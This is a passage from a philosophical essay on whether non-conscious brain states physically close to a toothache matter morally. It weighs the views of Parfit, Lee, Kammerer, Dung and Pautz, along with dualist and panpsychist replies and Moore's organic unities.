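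Lee compares his view with Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit imagines a teletransporter that scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. The copy remembers your childhood and plans to finish your book. Parfit thinks that a person's continued existence consists in certain physical and psychological connections over time, and that somebody who knows about all these connections already knows everything important about the case. He calls the question "But will it be me?" empty because, even if it has an answer, the answer does not reveal a further important fact. He also thinks that you could cease to exist and yet have something just as good as survival.

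The analogous claim about consciousness is that a creature could lack it and yet have something just as good. It might also be an empty question whether a lobster is conscious, once we know in detail how lobsters work. We feel that there must be a deep difference between being alive and being dead, and between having an inner life and having none. Lee thinks a reductionist should distrust both feelings.

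Parfit himself refused to extend his view to pain. He imagined an insect or an extraterrestrial that wriggles after an injury, and supposed that we know all about its behaviour and nervous system. He believed that "it is in great pain" and "it is a machine that feels nothing" would still describe two very different possibilities, and that whether a creature was unconscious or in great pain could never be merely a question of words. A behaviourist might say that the two statements just describe one situation in different ways, which Parfit found incredible.

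Many reductive physicalists would probably agree with him, but Lee thinks they are not entitled to. Lee seems right that, on a reductive view, the physical facts about the creature leave only one way its inner life could be, so the two opinions are just different ways of classifying the same situation. The choice between them may still matter, since one may group the creature with animals in agony and the other with thermostats, and one of these groupings may fit the morally important facts much better.

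Parfit's example is also more extreme than the moral contagion argument requires. He contrasts great pain with a machine that feels nothing, and most readers will imagine a fairly simple machine. Q is a state of a whole brain and is physically almost identical to agony. One can agree with Parfit that agony is vastly worse than anything in a simple machine and still think that P is only slightly worse than Q.

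But Lee points out an important weakness in the analogy. Parfit says what matters instead of identity, namely psychological continuity and connectedness, which usually accompany it. This explains why identity seemed so important and why we might do without it. The pluralist about consciousness has no such replacement, and does not claim to need one. So she can tell us that Q differs little from P but not what makes both of them bad. It would be easier to believe that Q is bad if we could name something that P and Q share and that plausibly makes a toothache bad.

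### Raising the neighbours or lowering consciousness

The small-differences principle limits how far apart the values of P and Q can be, but it does not fix either value. If the limit is 10, then −100 and −90 are acceptable, and so are −10 and 0. We can therefore reduce the gap between a conscious state, such as the toothache, and its neighbours either by treating the neighbours as nearly as important as we always took the toothache to be, or by deciding that the toothache never mattered as much as we thought.

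Raising the value of the neighbouring non-conscious states and lowering the value of conscious ones have very different practical consequences. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer observes that a brain under anaesthetic might still enter the non-conscious states closest to pain, and that most of us would find this curious but not worrying. Someone who raises the value of those states has to ask how close to pain they are. On the invented map, general anaesthesia takes the brain a long way from the toothache, so the patient has nothing to fear. But a drug that only cut the signal off from the last system needed for consciousness would be a very poor painkiller, even though the patient felt nothing. Someone who lowers the value of conscious states has no new worries about surgery, but she has less reason than before to use anaesthetics, except to keep the patient still.

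Bradley and Saad speak of reducing the moral significance of consciousness, but their inference about a near-future AI system instead raises the significance of similar non-conscious states. It treats a neural state very similar to consciousness as just as eligible to give its owner moral interests. They need only a modest version of this inference, because they hold that a system merits moral consideration whenever our evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has such interests.

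A comparison in Kammerer's *Sentientism still under threat* (2024) shows that giving moral value to similar non-conscious states need not reduce the value of conscious ones. Sexists are wrong to think that men have special rights, since women have the same rights, but men do have rights. Similarly, conscious pain could matter a great deal without mattering much more than the non-conscious states most similar to it. Kammerer attacks the view that it does matter much more, which he calls "distinctive sentientism".

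One of Kammerer's arguments concerns indeterminacy, the possibility that there is often no fact of the matter about whether a creature is conscious. The other concerns our reasons for thinking that experience has special value, and it lends some support to lowering consciousness. He argues that we are so confident that pain is bad because we seem to find this out directly, by attending to it. We can't settle most moral questions this way, and people have made mistakes about them. Many ancient Greeks saw nothing intrinsically bad about slavery, and Kant thought masturbation was a grave wrong. There seems to be no room for such mistakes about pain.

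But our experiences also seem to be simple, non-physical and immediately known. If physicalism is true, they are none of these things. Kammerer concludes that because introspection misleads us so badly about what experiences are, we cannot place much trust in it as a guide to their value. His argument undercuts a reason for thinking that pain is bad, but gives no reason for thinking that it isn't. He draws an analogy with a believer who holds that we must obey God because God is perfectly good, and who then becomes convinced that "God" is just a name for the whole of nature. God still exists, in a sense, but the believer has lost her reason to obey.

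Dung replies that introspection is unreliable about some things and reliable about others. Physicalists agree that people know when they are in pain and when they are seeing a red tomato, and people must know this by introspection. The mistakes all concern whether experience is something other than an ordinary physical or functional process, and the judgement that a pain is bad does not concern that question. Dung suggests, following Luke Muehlhauser, that this judgement has roughly the form "Whatever this is, this is really bad". Such a judgement can be true whether "this" refers to a pattern of neural firing or to something non-physical.

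Kammerer gives three replies to Dung. First, he argues that the badness of pain was supposed to be beyond doubt, and that a claim can easily lose that status. Finding a single mistake in the Bible should shake a reader who thinks it is infallible, but need not shake one who reads it as a fallible historical source. Second, he says that the badness of pain probably seemed beyond doubt because we seemed to know our pains immediately, which is one of the things physicalists deny. Third, he argues that the disputed judgement resembles the mistaken ones in a way that Dung overlooks. When we judge that experience has a value that the most similar non-conscious states lack, we set it apart from everything else, as we do when we judge that it is non-physical.

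The first two points show that we should be less certain that toothaches are bad, but the moral contagion argument needs only an ordinary, fallible belief that an intense toothache is bad. The third point is stronger, but it is about how experience compares with its neighbours, and the premise that a toothache is bad involves no such comparison. Dung's reply therefore successfully defends the premise the argument needs. But Kammerer gives us a reason to doubt that the neighbours of a toothache are harmless, and our confidence that they are harmless is the main reason the argument's conclusion seems absurd.

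Kammerer thinks that, strictly speaking, we know that pain is bad by grasping the concept of pain, and that we use introspection to find out when we are in pain. If that is right, the trouble is worse, because physicalists hold that nothing in the brain fits everything the concept implies. Dung avoids this problem only if judging that a pain is bad is more like pointing at something than like describing it. That is plausible for people who have a toothache, but less plausible for somebody who judges that a kind of pain they have never had would be terrible.

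Anyone who wants to accept the conclusion should not downgrade the moral importance of conscious states too far. If toothaches turned out not to be bad, the argument would lose its first premise and give us no reason to think that Q is bad. The case for the conclusion therefore depends on giving more moral weight to the non-conscious states that are physically similar to conscious ones. If we can't say what makes those non-conscious states bad, we are relying entirely on their similarity to pain.

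### What a toothache and its neighbours might share

Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, argues that mental states that may have no felt quality can do much to ground moral standing. He is responding to Irina Mikhalevich and Russell Powell, who treat phenomenal consciousness as a precondition of moral standing. He agrees that their evidence makes arthropods, the group that includes insects, much more likely to be conscious than people usually think. But he thinks a sceptic could still reasonably disagree, and that we would make more progress by giving up the precondition. His argument fits his view that planning and caring about one's future matter most in brain-damaged patients.

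David Papineau reaches a similar position by another route. According to Lee, he argued in 2002 that a surprisingly wide range of physical properties fit our use of the word "consciousness" equally well. His chapter in *The Importance of Being Conscious* is called "Consciousness Is Not the Key to Moral Standing". The two claims go together, because if several properties fit the word equally well, it would be strange for a creature's moral standing to depend on having one of them rather than another.

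Kammerer is most interested in desires. He adopts Peter Carruthers's account, on which a toothache is bad because the person wants it to stop and it doesn't. We can define a desire by what it does, without mentioning how it feels, so doubts about introspection do not affect desires in the same way. Desires also vary a great deal. A bacterium might count as wanting something in a very basic sense, because it detects some conditions and moves away from them, while a person can want her garden to flourish and also want never to stop caring about it. Kammerer thinks that more sophisticated desires matter more, and he advises against looking for a sharp line between creatures that matter and creatures that do not.

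In Q, the state at (60, 14) on the invented map, fourteen brain systems still receive the damage signal, one too few for consciousness. If the systems responsible for wanting and planning are among the fourteen, a person in Q still wants it to stop, and on the desire account Q is about as bad as the toothache. The desire account then reaches the conclusion of the moral contagion argument without the small-differences principle, and it also explains what makes Q bad. But if the system that dropped out was the one that produced the desire, Q may not be bad, even though it differs from the last conscious state by only one system. Whether the desire account supports or contradicts the conclusion therefore depends on which system drops out.

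It is also doubtful that desires explain why pain is bad. People want a toothache to stop because it feels awful, which suggests that it was already bad before they wanted it to stop. Many of our desires, such as hunger, fear and longing, also seem important partly because of how they feel. Without the feelings, they would be states that push behaviour in a certain direction, and it is unclear how much such states matter. Someone who defends the importance of desires by pointing to how important hunger seems is again relying on introspection.

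Chalmers tests these views with a thought experiment. A runaway trolley is heading for one conscious human, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill five zombies. The zombies behave exactly as humans do, and they have whatever plans and desires a creature can have without experience. If plans and desires were all that mattered, and mattered equally in everybody, you should let the human die. Most people's first reaction is to save the human, which is some evidence that consciousness matters in its own right.

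They are weaker evidence that zombies do not matter at all. Suppose we can add up the moral weight of lives. If a human life has weight 1 and a zombie's life has weight z, it is better to save one human than five zombies whenever z is below 0.2. If you would also save the human rather than a hundred zombies, z must be below 0.01. Only someone who would sacrifice any number of zombies to save one human is committed to giving them no weight.

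We learn even less about Q from the thought experiment. Chalmers's zombies are physically identical to us but lack experience. A reductive physicalist thinks they are impossible, because anything physically identical to a brain in P is in P, and therefore has a toothache. She can replace them with silicon creatures that behave as we do. These would not have toothaches if a toothache is a pattern of neural firing. But their states are nothing like P in neural terms, so even if we are right to sacrifice them, it doesn't follow that P's close neighbours are harmless.

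A direct test of the conclusion would require us to imagine five people whose brains lack only one receiving system needed for consciousness. They have a toothache, and they hold their jaws, groan and beg for a dentist, but they feel nothing. A sixth person has the same toothache and feels it. If there is only time to treat either the five or the one, it is not obvious whom to treat, and it is hard to think about the choice without forgetting that the five are supposed to feel nothing.

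## The view that the argument counts against physicalism

Some readers will be sure that they should treat one person with a toothache rather than five people in the non-conscious state Q, who groan but feel nothing. If badness adds up across people, this choice implies that Q is less than a fifth as bad as a toothache. According to the moral contagion argument, Q is nearly as bad as a toothache, so if these readers are right, one of the argument's premises must be false. Anti-physicalists reject the premise that the toothache is identical to P, a physical or functional state.

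### The argument in reverse

1. An intense toothache is very bad in itself.
2. Q is not nearly as bad.
3. A big difference in intrinsic value requires a big difference in intrinsic nature.
4. Therefore, the toothache differs greatly from Q in its intrinsic nature.
5. P differs only slightly from Q in its intrinsic nature.
6. Therefore, the toothache is not P.

The toothache is very different from Q, but P is not, so the toothache is not P. The third premise is another form of the small-differences principle. A reductive physicalist who used that principle to show that Q is bad can hardly object to the premise.

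*Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019) describes the debate about Levy's views as a case where one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Both sides can accept that if phenomenal consciousness makes no difference, then it doesn't matter. Levy argues that it makes no difference and therefore doesn't matter, while an opponent can argue that it matters and therefore makes a difference. The paper endorses Geoffrey Lee's worry that neither side may have a starting point that the other has to accept.

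The second premise is the most open to doubt. In *Sentience and Morality*, McGinn asks what we should say about unconscious pain, if it is possible. He finds the answer unclear, but thinks that unconscious pain would count to some degree, though less than conscious pain, and that surely one ought to do something about it. This is compatible with the premise, which allows Q to be somewhat bad. On the invented map, Q is at (60, 19), where a limit of 10 per unit gave it a value of −90 or worse. The reversed argument works if Q's value is −50, and works with more room to spare if it is −20. But McGinn's feeling that conscious pain is worse is not enough, because the argument requires confidence that it is *much* worse.

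### Pautz's rock inside a rock

Pautz's significance argument is the most detailed attempt to refute reductive physicalism along these lines, but it relies mainly on three nonmoral ways in which consciousness is significant: it is unlike anything else, it gives us reasons for our beliefs, and it lets us easily think about one definite thing and not another.

Suppose you see a purple oval between a blue sphere and a green cube, or merely hallucinate them. Either way, you can know that blue is more like purple than like green. Pautz concludes that experience relates us to properties such as blueness, even when nothing around us is blue. He calls this the conscious-of relation and asks which physical relation it could be.

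He answers on the physicalist's behalf that you are conscious of roundness when you are in a brain state that round things normally cause and that can influence your thoughts. We can call this tracking. The condition about thoughts excludes things like thermometers, which respond to temperature without being conscious of it.

Pautz then imagines a planet, Black-and-White Earth, where every object has a smaller object sealed inside it. The outer objects are black, grey or white. Every black object contains a red one, every grey object a reddish-orange one and every white object a green one. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so that changing either would change the other. When an inhabitant called Mary looks at a black rock, her visual system responds to both the black outside and the red inside. She has never seen red, and nobody has told her about it.

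A physicalist will want to say that Mary is conscious only of the black. Pautz grants that some precise physical relation, which he calls tracking-17, holds between her brain state and the black but not the red. But another relation, tracking-18, holds between her brain state and the red but not the black. Its definition is nearly the same, with one more step in the chain of causes. His argument about reasons is then as follows.

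1. If reductive physicalism is true, being conscious of a colour is standing in some physical relation to it, such as tracking-17.
2. Mary stands in that relation to the outer colours, and in a nearly identical relation, tracking-18, to the inner ones.
3. Being conscious of the outer colours gives her a reason to believe that black is more like dark grey than like white.
4. She has no comparable reason to believe that red is more like reddish-orange than like green.
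5. Two nearly identical relations cannot differ so greatly in the reasons they provide.
6. Therefore, reductive physicalism is false.

A physicalist who denies the fourth premise has to say that Mary can know what the inner colours are like without having seen them. Pautz finds this absurd, because breaking the outer shells would then give her no new reasons for beliefs about red. A physicalist who denies the fifth premise has to say that tracking-17 matters enormously and tracking-18 not at all. Starting with a different relation would not help, because there would be very similar relations to that one too.

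The argument about dissimilarity does not depend on a premise about reasons. If being conscious of black is tracking-17, then Mary's relation to black is almost the same as her relation to red, although the black is vividly present to her and the red is not present at all. Pautz compares this with someone who had a headache this morning and says he is now in an almost identical state, but that we shouldn't worry because the new state isn't an experience of any kind. Pautz then adds a yellow rock inside the red one. Physically, Mary's relation to red differs about as much from her relation to black as from her relation to yellow, yet the first difference seems vast and the second trivial.

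For the argument about definite thought, Pautz imagines a couple, Harry and Sally, from different planets. Blue things normally caused a certain brain state in Harry's species, and yellow things caused it in Sally's. Their daughter goes into that state spontaneously and hallucinates a colour. On the tracking view, she hallucinates blue going by the history of Harry's species, and yellow going by the history of Sally's. The physicalist could say that there is no fact about which colour she hallucinates, but Pautz thinks this is impossible for something as vivid as a colour. The physicalist could instead say that the colour depends on the mother's species, which is consistent but looks arbitrary.

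### From reasons to pain

Although Pautz's conclusion concerns belief, he supports his version of the small-differences principle with an example about pain. Pain-17 and pain-18 are two very similar degrees of pain, and it would be absurd to say we have a reason to relieve the first but none to relieve the second. The example is persuasive, but because both states are pains, it doesn't show that a pain and a similar state that *isn't* a pain must be similar in value.

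Pautz gives an example closer to what the argument needs in *The Epistemic Value of Conscious Acquaintance*, a talk based on his 2017 paper. Suppose a man is losing his hair one strand at a time, and having exactly 1,017 hairs left gives him an enormous reason to be depressed, but having 1,016 gives him none. Pautz calls such isolated peaks of importance "normative singularities", and thinks we should reject them for consciousness as we do for hair. He limits the principle to properties that are specific versions of one general property, as scarlet and crimson are specific versions of red. P and Q meet this condition if both are degrees of broadcasting, one to twenty systems and the other to nineteen.

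The physicalist could instead allow that the neighbours matter too, which is less absurd for pain than for belief. A reason to believe something is normally a reason that the believer can use, and Mary cannot use her supposed reasons about red. The badness of a state does not seem to depend similarly on whether its owner can use it. So Pautz's argument might refute reductive physicalism even if the reversed moral argument does not. A physicalist who accepts that Q is bad still has to answer Pautz.

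Lee's pluralism, on which some non-conscious states matter as much as conscious ones, seems to give Mary her surplus reasons. Pautz objects that Lee considers only comparisons between creatures, such as a human and a robot, and that the view fails when both relations occur in a single person. But Pautz's own definitions suggest a reply. He says that Mary's brain also contains thought-like representations, which the outer colours cause in one way and the inner colours in the other. A pluralist could say that these representations amount to beliefs about the outer colours and to something very similar, "beliefs-18", about the inner ones. Tracking-18 would then give Mary a reason for a belief-18 about red, not for a belief about red. That is strange, but it does not imply that she knows what red is like. The reply violates Pautz's principle as stated, which requires similar relations to support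 the same attitude, but it keeps the idea behind the principle, because similar relations still support similar attitudes.

Cutter (2017) argues from morality against certain kinds of physicalism. We can state one conflict between physicalism and morality as a version of Pautz's dilemma. If Q is nearly as bad as a toothache, the line between conscious and non-conscious states does not have the importance we give it. If Q is harmless, there is a normative singularity at P. Anyone who can accept neither consequence has a reason to deny that the toothache is P.

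Indeterminacy about consciousness provides another moral argument against physicalism. Dung describes an argument that physicalism makes it indeterminate which beings are conscious, and that this indeterminacy is incompatible with the moral relevance of consciousness. One can keep the moral relevance, deny the indeterminacy and reject physicalism. Jonathan Simon also discusses arguments of this kind. Cutter's later objection that physicalism puts many conscious beings where there seems to be only one is different from both this argument and the argument from moral contagion.

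Pautz's chapter in *The Importance of Being Conscious*, which the bookseller jpc lists for release on 3 December 2026, is titled "Mary on Black and White Earth: The Significance Argument against Identity Physicalism". "Identity physicalism" is a clearer name for the target than "reductive materialism" was, since the argument does not apply to physicalists who think that experiences depend on physical states without being identical to them. The book groups the chapter with those on knowledge and belief, and Cutter's, Lee's and Papineau's with those on morality. Anyone who uses Pautz's argument in the dispute about pain has to supply the moral premises.

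### How a dualist escapes

A property dualist thinks that a toothache involves a basic, non-physical property in addition to P. She can agree that P and Q are physically almost the same and still say that when the last receiving system drops out, the person loses far more than that system, because the non-physical property disappears too. Similarly, moving a light switch by a few millimetres can fill a room with light, and a lit room is very different from a dark one even though the switch has barely moved.

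The map makes the difference between the two views easier to see. P has a value of −100, and suppose that Q is neutral. They are one physical unit apart. Let *e* be the natural difference that the experience adds, measured in the same units. The small-differences principle, with a limit of 10 per unit, then requires

100 ≤ 10 · (1 + *e*)

so *e* must be at least 9. A reductive physicalist has to set *e* at 0, because on her view the experience adds nothing to P. The dualist can set it at 9 or at 900. She therefore keeps the small-differences principle and still says that Q is harmless.

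This is why Lee makes his pluralism conditional on reductive physicalism. If property dualism is true, he says, consciousness is a fundamental ingredient of reality and so is obviously important in at least one sense. Pautz (2017), in *New Arguments for an Emergentist Theory of Consciousness*, holds that something happens in brains of a certain complexity that is unlike anything else in nature. On his view, the brain has a built-in capacity to make us conscious of shapes, colours and smells, and being conscious of them cannot be defined in physical terms.

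One can say this without being a dualist. Pautz compares consciousness with reasons for action, as Parfit and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon understand them. They hold that reasons cannot be defined in ordinary factual terms. But if a child is drowning, you have a reason to jump in, and you could not lose that reason unless some other fact changed. Similarly, experiences might depend necessarily on brain states, so that zombies are impossible, without being definable as brain states. Pautz does not choose between this kind of physicalism and dualism, both of which allow *e* to be large.

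But making experience fundamental does not guarantee that *e* is large. Physicists treat mass as fundamental, and a mass of 60 grams is still very similar to a mass of 59. Unfeeling robots might likewise have a second non-physical property that is very similar to consciousness. Moral contagion would then threaten the dualist too, with the robots' property in the role of Q. Pautz recognises this possibility, but replies that nothing could be intrinsically like consciousness without being consciousness, just as nothing could be intrinsically like a colour without being a colour. That is an extra claim, and it rests on the same sense of a vast difference that the reductive physicalist distrusts.

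### Where the switch goes

The dualist needs laws of nature that determine which brain states produce experiences. On the invented map, one such law might be that a damage signal produces a toothache if it reaches at least fifteen systems. The dualist may be unable to explain why the threshold is fifteen rather than fourteen. If we plot value against physical position alone, value jumps as sharply on her view as it does for a physicalist who accepts such jumps. Anyone who finds it incredible that so much badness could depend on one more system receiving the signal should find it incredible on either view.

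The dualist can explain the cliff by saying that the value jumps because the experience disappears, and that the experience disappears because of a law. We are used to laws with unexplained numbers, such as the strength of gravity. An unexplained jump in what matters seems harder to accept, because we expect a moral difference to have a reason. This is a real advantage for the dualist, though her view requires extra laws. The advantage is smaller for those who say that the brain state makes the experience *necessary*, since they cannot say that the threshold merely happens to hold in our universe.

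Pautz himself makes this sort of complaint about a rival theory, on which consciousness is irreducible but depends on how the brain tracks the world. He says the theory would let a minute physical difference produce an enormous mental one. To avoid the same objection to his own view, he predicts a profound, still undiscovered physical difference between brain states that produce consciousness and those that do not. He also expects the laws connecting brains with experiences to be regular once we know them.

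That prediction would help the reductive physicalist just as much. If a profound physical difference separates conscious from non-conscious brain states, she can identify consciousness with the physical feature that only the conscious ones have. The toothache would then have no close non-conscious neighbours, at least among the states that brains actually enter, so neither the moral contagion argument nor its reverse would apply. Pautz half acknowledges this. He says that if seeing consisted in a special ray that left the eye and occurred nowhere else in nature, consciousness could have a complicated physical definition and still be unlike anything else. He thinks the facts are against this, because the world is full of similar tracking relations. But tracking relations run between brains and their surroundings, and a physicalist who identifies the toothache with a pattern inside the brain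 doesn't need them to be special. To answer her, Pautz has to rely on his earlier claim that neural patterns cannot explain how we come to be conscious of properties such as roundness, which is more plausible for the shape of a tomato than for the pain of a toothache.

### If there is experience everywhere

Panpsychists avoid having to say where experience begins. If the basic parts of matter have simple experiences, no brain state is wholly without experience, so strictly speaking none of the states physically similar to a toothache is non-conscious. In the moral contagion argument, value spreads to states that nobody feels, whereas on the panpsychist view experience is everywhere, along with whatever value simple experiences have. According to Lee, consciousness would keep its fundamental importance on this view, as on dualism.

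Panpsychism does not imply that pebbles suffer. A panpsychist can say that an electron's experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that only a complicated combination of simple experiences amounts to a toothache. But the brains at (60, 15) and (60, 14) contain almost the same simple experiences in almost the same arrangement. The panpsychist therefore still faces a version of the old question, which is whether the experiences at (60, 14) also combine into something like a toothache.

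If the tiny experiences combine, somebody really suffers at (60, 14). That is unsurprisingly bad, and the panpsychist needs no principle about small differences to say so. If they don't combine, a slight physical change has turned one person's agony into billions of tiny experiences that may not be bad at all, and the panpsychist needs a law about where combination stops. Such a law moves the switch from the beginning of experience to the beginning of pain. The switch disappears only if combination is gradual, but then the sufferer does not become free of pain when the last system drops out. The panpsychist must therefore give up the judgement that made the reversed argument attractive, that the people at (60, 14) are in no distress.

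### Two ways of thinking about a toothache

Physicalists can try to explain why the gap between P and Q seems so large. A dentist who has never had a toothache can think of it as the brain state that a rotten molar causes. Somebody who has had one can also think of it by remembering how it felt, which philosophers call using a phenomenal concept. Thoughts of this kind are a little like the experiences they are about. Unlike the thought of neurons firing sixty times per second, the thought of a drill on an exposed nerve makes some people wince.

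Many physicalists use phenomenal concepts to answer an argument by the philosopher Frank Jackson, from whom Pautz borrowed the name Mary. Jackson's Mary learns all the physical facts about colour vision in a black-and-white room, and when she first sees something red, she seems to learn a further fact. These physicalists reply that she acquires a new concept of a brain state she already knew about in physical terms.

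If P is a toothache, we have a phenomenal concept of it, but we have none of Q, because nobody can experience Q. So when we compare the two, we think of P vividly and of Q only through a dry description or as a blank. We could easily mistake this difference between our thoughts for a difference between the brain states. If we describe both states in physical terms, P as a broadcast to twenty systems and Q as a broadcast to nineteen, they no longer seem so different.

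An anti-physicalist can object that this last test is unfair. When we think of P only as a broadcast to twenty systems, it stops seeming bad as well. If physical descriptions hide the badness of a toothache, they may also hide how different the toothache is from Q. This is a good objection, and it means the physicalist cannot appeal to the physical descriptions alone. But her explanation doesn't depend on the test, because it requires only that we have never compared P and Q in the same terms.

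Pautz says his argument is separate from the usual puzzle about why physical facts do not seem to explain experience. He is willing to grant that an experience could be identical to a physical state even if nobody could work this out by reflection. But he argues that Mary's relations to black and to red would then be almost the same, and he thinks we know they are not, just as we know that the colour black is not very similar to the note middle C.

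He is right that phenomenal concepts do not remove the implication. A reductive physicalist has to accept that Mary's two relations are very similar, and use phenomenal concepts to explain why this sounds absurd. The comparison with middle C doesn't show that the physicalist is wrong, because we have seen black and heard middle C and can compare the two experiences. Mary has never been aware of her relation to red, so she has nothing to compare with her experience of black, and introspection can't show her that the two relations differ.

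In his talk, Pautz takes up Lee's question of how we could know such things. He answers that we know some substantial truths about experience just by thinking, for instance that seeing red must resemble seeing reddish orange. He says we know in the same way that pain by its nature gives us a reason to want it to stop. Both examples are convincing, but neither compares an experience with a state that nobody has ever felt. The first compares two experiences, and the second is about pain alone.

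### Whether a judgement about value can count against physicalism

It seems odd to use a moral judgement to find out whether a toothache is physical. A judge may be certain that an offender deserves blame, and may also think that nobody deserves blame for what the laws of physics made inevitable. Together these views imply that the laws did not make the offence inevitable, but we would not expect physicists to give up a deterministic theory because of the judge's certainty.

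Anti-physicalists can reply that everyone in this dispute relies on judgements about value. The physicalist who accepts that Q is bad relies on the small-differences principle, which no experiment supports. Reductive physicalism, unlike the judge's theory, is not an established physical theory. Pautz thinks the main argument for it is that it is the simplest view, given that physical events have physical causes. If a simple theory leads to enough absurd results, it becomes reasonable to prefer an available alternative.

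The judgement that Q is harmless may also assume what it is supposed to prove. If we think Q is harmless for the reason Lee gives about zombies, that their "pain" is nothing like ours, we have already assumed what a reductive physicalist denies. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, makes a similar complaint about many arguments for the moral weight of consciousness, and suggests that a being may matter morally because of its functional properties. The anti-physicalist can answer that people who have never heard of dualism, and many who reject it, would also judge Q harmless. But people with no theory of pain can still imagine it as either on or off, like a light, and so can physicalists.

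The strength of the evidence depends on how likely we would be to judge Q harmless if physicalism were true. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives reductive physicalism a probability of 60 per cent and its rivals 40 per cent. She thinks people would be 95 per cent likely to judge Q harmless if one of the rivals were true. If phenomenal concepts would make people 80 per cent likely to judge Q harmless even if reductive physicalism were true, her confidence in physicalism should fall only to about 56 per cent. If people would be only 20 per cent likely to make that judgment under reductive physicalism, it should fall to about 24 per cent.

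Pautz would object to treating the judgement as a fact about human psychology. He thinks we can see that it is true, and if we can, it counts decisively against any theory that implies otherwise. But if physicalism were true, people would have vivid concepts of their pains but not of physically similar non-conscious states, and they would probably be just as sure that they could see that the judgement is true.

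## The view that a small physical difference can make a large moral difference

A reductive physicalist may grant that our concepts of pain exaggerate the difference between a toothache and physically similar states, yet remain sure that a state nobody feels is harmless. She can then reject the small-differences principle. If a damage signal must reach all twenty systems to be conscious, she assigns a value of −100 to P, at (60, 20) on the invented map, and 0 to Q, at (60, 19).

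Someone who holds this view can keep the ordinary judgement about unfelt pain without adding anything to physics. But she still has to explain how such a small physical difference can make such a large difference in value.

### Freezing water and faulty proofs

Water cooled from 20 degrees Celsius to 1 degree is still liquid, but cooling it by another two degrees normally turns it solid. It doesn't become steadily less liquid as the temperature falls, even though whether it is liquid depends entirely on what its molecules are doing. The physicalist can say that pain depends on brain activity in a similar way, so we cannot assume that pain fades gradually whenever brain activity changes gradually.

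The example of freezing water helps the physicalist less than it seems to. Cooling a gram of water by one degree Celsius removes about 4.2 joules of heat, whereas freezing it at 0°C removes about 334 joules, as much as cooling it by 80 degrees would. The molecules also stop sliding past one another and settle into a crystal. Water and ice are therefore very different physically even at almost the same temperature. If P and Q were like water and ice, they would differ greatly in their intrinsic nature, and the physicalist would not need to reject the small-differences principle.

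A mathematical proof is a better example, because the change is small. If you change a plus sign to a minus sign in line 40 of a hundred-line proof, the result may prove nothing, even though the other 99 lines are unchanged. Similarly, a broadcast that reaches nineteen systems instead of twenty may not be nineteen-twentieths of a pain.

So a property can be all-or-nothing even if the facts it depends on vary by degrees. But the small-differences principle is about intrinsic value, and a proof is valuable mostly because it is useful. Other mathematicians build on the theorem, and if line 40 is false, their results may be wrong too. Similarly, it matters enormously to a skater whether the ice on the frozen pond will hold her, but the pond doesn't matter for its own sake.

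A small physical change can greatly alter how useful a thing is, because usefulness depends on the thing's effects on the rest of the world. A key with one damaged tooth is nearly the same piece of metal as before, but it no longer opens the lock. Intrinsic value does not depend on effects, so it cannot change suddenly for that reason. If P is terrible and Q is harmless, something about the two states themselves has to explain the difference.

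Some people value mathematical understanding for its own sake. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a gap in it, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. The 1993 version was not a proof, but it contained most of the ideas of the successful one, and the understanding it offered seems to have been nearly as valuable. Achievements are better examples for the physicalist. A mountaineer who turns back ten metres below the summit of Everest has not climbed Everest, and someone who thinks achievements are good in themselves may say that she has missed something of great value. One could equally say that her climb was almost as great an achievement as a successful one, and that summits seem so important because they are easy to count.

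### Wholes and their parts

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. His main example was awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness of something dull also has little value, but awareness of the beautiful object is very valuable. Moore meant that this awareness is good for its own sake, so his example avoids the problem with the key and pond examples.

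Gwen Bradford applies the idea to consciousness and welfare, in a passage that Joseph Gough (2024) quotes in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*. Bradford thinks something can be good for a person who is unaware of it, but is worth more when the person is conscious of it. Consciousness brings the good thing into the person's experience, and the resulting unity adds value. A physicalist could similarly say that in a toothache, the damage signal and the systems for attention, memory and speech are each harmless alone but together form a terrible whole.

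But a whole can be worth much more than its parts without losing all its value as soon as one part is missing. Suppose that the badness of a damage signal depends on its firing rate x multiplied by the number y of systems that receive it:

V(x, y) = −100 · (x/60) · (y/20)

The toothache at (60, 20) has a value of −100. The value is 0 if the nerve cells do not fire or if no system receives their signal. Neither part is bad alone, so the toothache is an organic unity. Yet the value at (60, 19) is −95, a change of 5, which is within a limit of 10 per unit. Someone can therefore agree with Moore about organic unities and still conclude that Q is nearly as bad as a toothache.

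The physicalist needs a much more fragile whole, with a value of −100 when all twenty systems receive the signal and 0 when any of them does not. Moore's account allows for such wholes, but his example does not support them, because removing all awareness of a painting is a large change. If you removed one brushstroke, or made the viewer slightly short-sighted, the experience would presumably still be almost as good. A single wrong note can spoil a song, but it does so by jarring the listener, and a jarring experience is very different from a pleasant one.

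Moore also held that two things with exactly the same intrinsic nature must have the same intrinsic value. But his remarks on organic unities don't settle whether a small change in intrinsic nature can make a large change in value.

Consciousness might be unusually sensitive to small physical differences. Chalmers has an argument about what would happen to experience if surgeons gradually replaced somebody's nerve cells with silicon chips. Mogensen's reply, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, relies on the assumption that conscious neural activity has a particular kind of holistic structure, which he admits is controversial. Even if the assumption is true, it concerns when a brain is conscious, and we would need a further reason to think that value comes and goes with the whole structure.

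### Consciousness as the difference that counts

The physicalist has a more direct answer, which is that P is terrible and Q is harmless because only P hurts. On her view, the difference between hurting and not hurting is the difference between a broadcast to twenty systems and a broadcast to nineteen. We have no reason to expect a count of systems to make the importance of this difference obvious, just as we wouldn't expect a description of a murder that mentioned only the movements of particles to make its wrongness obvious.

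She can add that moral explanations have to end somewhere. Someone who thinks that pain is bad because it frustrates a desire will eventually be unable to explain why frustrated desires are bad. It is at least as natural to stop at "because it hurts." This answer is plainly about value for its own sake, and it makes the size of the physical difference irrelevant. A difference matters if it is of the right kind, and the difference between pain and its absence is the clearest example we have of that kind.

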